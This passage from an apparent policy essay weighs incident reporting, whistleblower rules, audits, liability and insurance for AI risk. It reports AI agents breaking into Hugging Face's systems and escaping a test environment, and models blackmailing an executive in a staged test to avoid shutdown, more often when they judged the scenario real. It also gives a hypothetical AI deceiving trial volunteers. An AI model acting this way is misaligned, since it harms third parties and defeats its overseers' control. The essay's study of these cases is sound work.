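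Fines add little pressure. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. The public cannot get either state's incident reports through records requests, and New York's RAISE Act creates no right for individuals to sue.

### Have these laws produced any reports?

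California had published nothing about incident reports by early December 2026, and its first yearly summary is not due until January. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Apparently no penalty has followed.

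California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, Axios reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. The attack probably changed its incentives, since a company that already discloses its failures benefits if its competitors must do the same.

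OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report in Europe. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

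The larger gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a developer uses for research before putting them on the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack involved both the unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have been on the market. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack.

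The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The power to ask follow-up questions is an advantage over California's system because the regulator does not have to rely on the developer's own summary. The office can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone over these incidents.

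### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts the reports in a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover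 accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) credits the systematic study of incidents with a drastic fall in aviation accidents. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the share due to reporting is uncertain. A voluntary reporting system can't measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report their mistakes, but it can reveal hazards that regulators hadn't thought to look for.

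Aviation's experience suggests that AI laws should cover near misses. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) finds that American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research all cover near misses or other early signs of harm. Ortega proposes that developers set out their reasons for believing a model is safe, then tell the government within 24 hours of any event that weakens one of those reasons, even if no one has been hurt. Officials could then require repairs. The proposal covers only released models, so it would have to be extended to cover an escape like the one in July.

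Copying the promise of confidentiality would be harder, because only a handful of companies could have written an anonymous report about an advanced model escaping from a test, whereas thousands of pilots could have written one about a bad landing. Immunity also protects developers from punishment for what they report, which encourages honesty but does little to penalize them for taking the risk. The EU has chosen a middle course. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the developer can still face a penalty, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

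### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal dangers that managers would prefer not to report. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days, another quick response to a scandal. The change removed a serious obstacle to learning about other hidden risks.

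SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The final text protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a danger while doing other work might not be covered. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, though other New York laws may help. The EU extended its general whistleblower rules to the AI Act in August 2026.

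Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to speak up, since they can still lose friends, promotions and future jobs. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large American corporate frauds came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter. None of the AI laws described here offers whistleblowers a reward.

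A whistleblower must also recognize the danger. OpenAI overlooked the significance of its agents' messages in May, and legal protection would have helped little if nobody at the company thought there was anything to report.

### Who gets to inspect, and who sees the results?

An outside auditor can look for problems that employees have missed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits of algorithms with audits in fields such as finance and environmental protection. Every established system it examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as entering a factory or reading financial records. Outsiders examining AI have often lacked this access. Buolamwini and Gebru could run Gender Shades because anyone could submit photographs to the companies' software, but nobody can test an unreleased model that way.

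Giving outside investigators access is not much use if the company controls which questions they can pursue. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public still learned a great deal about the agents from their published findings, but the researchers could not say whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly, which a regulator or court would most want to know.

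It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of hiring pollution auditors. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution. AI audits involve more judgment than measuring pollution, so a developer that picks its own auditor may have even more influence over the result.

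Legislators have been reluctant to require audits. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 required yearly outside audits, with a delay to let the auditing industry grow, according to the California State Assembly. Lawmakers then removed the requirement, and New York removed a similar one after fierce opposition. Developers in both states only have to disclose how they use outside assessors. Illinois has since required audits in SB 315, CSIS reports.

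After the summer's incidents, California enacted two more laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. AI safety groups supported SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it. The laws help build the auditing profession that Newsom's proposed mandatory checks would need, but they don't appear to require any developer to hire an auditor.

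Deciding whether to publish the results is harder. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can hide unwelcome results behind confidentiality agreements, or use favorable ones to distract from other failures. Clearview AI advertised its accuracy across demographic groups while facing lawsuits over how it had obtained its photographs. But publishing everything could reveal trade secrets or help hackers. Publishing a summary and giving the complete report to a regulator would avoid most of that damage, as long as the regulator had enough expert staff to read it.

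### Making small cases pay for large risks

Liability is weakest for the largest dangers, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe and there might be no court left to hear the case. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for such risks earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that reveals an uninsurable risk of a much larger one.

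Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. Those who become ill can sue for their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will harm people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could have foreseen a 10 percent chance of a case like this, with $10 million in injuries, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

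| | Expected harm | Added to damages if the small case happens |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the trial | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.0001% × $10 trillion = $10 million | $10 million ÷ 10% = $100 million |
| Total | $11 million | $110 million |

Under ordinary rules, the developer expects to pay $1 million, so it would reject a $5 million precaution that prevented both harms. Under Weil's rule, it faces a 10 percent chance of paying $110 million, or $11 million on average, so the precaution becomes worthwhile. The approach resembles Shavell's idea of raising damages to make up for cases that don't reach court, but Weil applies it to a case that may never reach one.

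The punitive damages would depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. They would be $1 billion if a jury put the probability at one in 100,000, but $10 million if it chose one in ten million. Expert witnesses could defend either estimate, and past accidents would offer little help in choosing between them.

American law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would not require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The ratio is ten in the example above and would be 100 for the $1 billion award. Weil could reply that the Court was thinking about punishment, whereas these damages put a price on a risk, but a developer would certainly appeal.

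The proposal also works only if a small disaster comes first and a victim sues. Huxiu noted in September that Hugging Face had not publicly sought to hold OpenAI responsible and was working with it on repairs. By October, however, Bot Mutiny listed a lawsuit connected with the attack. Extra damages might tempt more victims to sue, but they would also give developers a stronger reason to hide near misses. Shapira and Zingales warned of a similar effect from heavier penalties for polluters.

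No legislature appears to have adopted the idea, and the closest bills deal with ordinary liability. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have made developers pay for some injuries to people who were not users, without proof of carelessness. That September, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to apply product liability to AI systems. Either bill would make compensation easier to win, which Weil's proposal also needs, but neither is designed to make developers pay for risking a catastrophe that didn't happen. According to Axios, a court might also have to divide responsibility among the model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that adapted the model and the user.

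### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Developers would pay premiums every year, so a risk would cost them money before it caused harm. An insurer that had known about PFOA could have raised DuPont's premiums right away or required an incinerator as a condition of coverage. Insurance also ensures that victims can be compensated even if the developer goes bankrupt.

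The United States already requires something similar for nuclear power. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, reactor owners across the country contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. The shared fund gives each owner a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the law also caps the industry's liability, so the public carries the risk of losses above the cap. AI developers might ask for a similar cap in exchange for carrying insurance.

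An insurer can't sensibly price a risk it doesn't know about, or one with no history of claims. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, which suggests they did not trust their estimates. Compulsory insurance could therefore lead to very high premiums, or to policies with so many exclusions that they cover little. It would work better if insurers could see the incident reports and audits before setting premiums.

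### Can a staged experiment stand in for a scandal?

Researchers can sometimes make a model's hidden tendency visible before it hurts anyone. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown.

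Anthropic then ran variations of the test on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

The story spread widely because "AI blackmails engineer" is as easy to grasp as a real scandal. Anthropic published its test so that others could use it, and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never chose blackmail. But the newer model was also better at recognizing tests, so it may have become safer or may have learned to behave well when the situation looked artificial. There is little public evidence that other developers delayed a release or changed their training because of the results.

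Critics object that such experiments mislead. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had arranged the facts so that blackmail looked like the obvious way for the model to avoid being shut down, and that putting so much important information side by side was unnatural. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared this kind of work to 1970s studies of ape language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

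The objection is fair about frequency, since a rate of 96 percent in a staged dilemma is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone at work. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the result. In one analysis, Claude chose blackmail in 55 percent of trials when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had only been playing a part, it should have chosen blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested, though what a model writes is an imperfect guide to what causes its behavior. Arnold and Llerena note that people had dismissed earlier examples of AI cheating as contrived, and that the Hugging Face attack was much harder to dismiss.

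The reaction to Mythos suggests that an experiment has more effect when officials can see how someone could immediately exploit the danger it reveals. Spies and criminals already exploit software flaws, so the White House needed no explanation of why a model that finds thousands of them matters, whereas nobody yet had a comparable reason to fear a chatbot that blackmails people.

Companies choose whether to publish their experiments, and one that publishes may attract criticism that a silent competitor avoids. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. Outside researchers can reduce this problem by testing every company's released models in the same way, as long as they don't need permission.

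### Which obstacle does each measure remove?

A developer can face few consequences for a hidden risk because nobody outside the company knows about it, nobody can prove what happened, or nobody can sue. The proposals address different parts of this problem.

| Measure | Nobody knows | Nobody can prove it | Nobody can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Helps, if the law covers near misses | Helps, if officials can demand more detail | No direct help |
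| Whistleblower protection | Helps, if an employee sees the danger | Helps, if the employee has documents | No direct help |
| Outside audits | Helps, if auditors choose what to examine | Helps most | No direct help |
| Weil's punitive damages | No direct help | No direct help | Helps, if a smaller case comes first |
| Compulsory insurance | Helps slightly, if insurers ask questions | No direct help | Ensures that there is money to pay |
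| Published experiments | Helps with tendencies, less with actual events | Helps slightly | No direct help |

Weil's proposal and compulsory insurance both depend on information that developers now mostly keep to themselves, so reports and audits probably have to come first. But if only officials can read the reports, they don't help victims sue, and the regulator needs the power to order changes itself. The AI Office has that power, and Newsom's advisers want California to have it too.

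A narrower duty would help with all three obstacles. A law could require any developer whose AI system breaks into someone else's computers to tell the victim within days and hand over the relevant logs. The victim would then know what had happened, have evidence of it, and be able to fix the weakness or sue. California already requires companies to tell people affected by a data breach, but a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. Two companies learned of such break-ins only from Anthropic.
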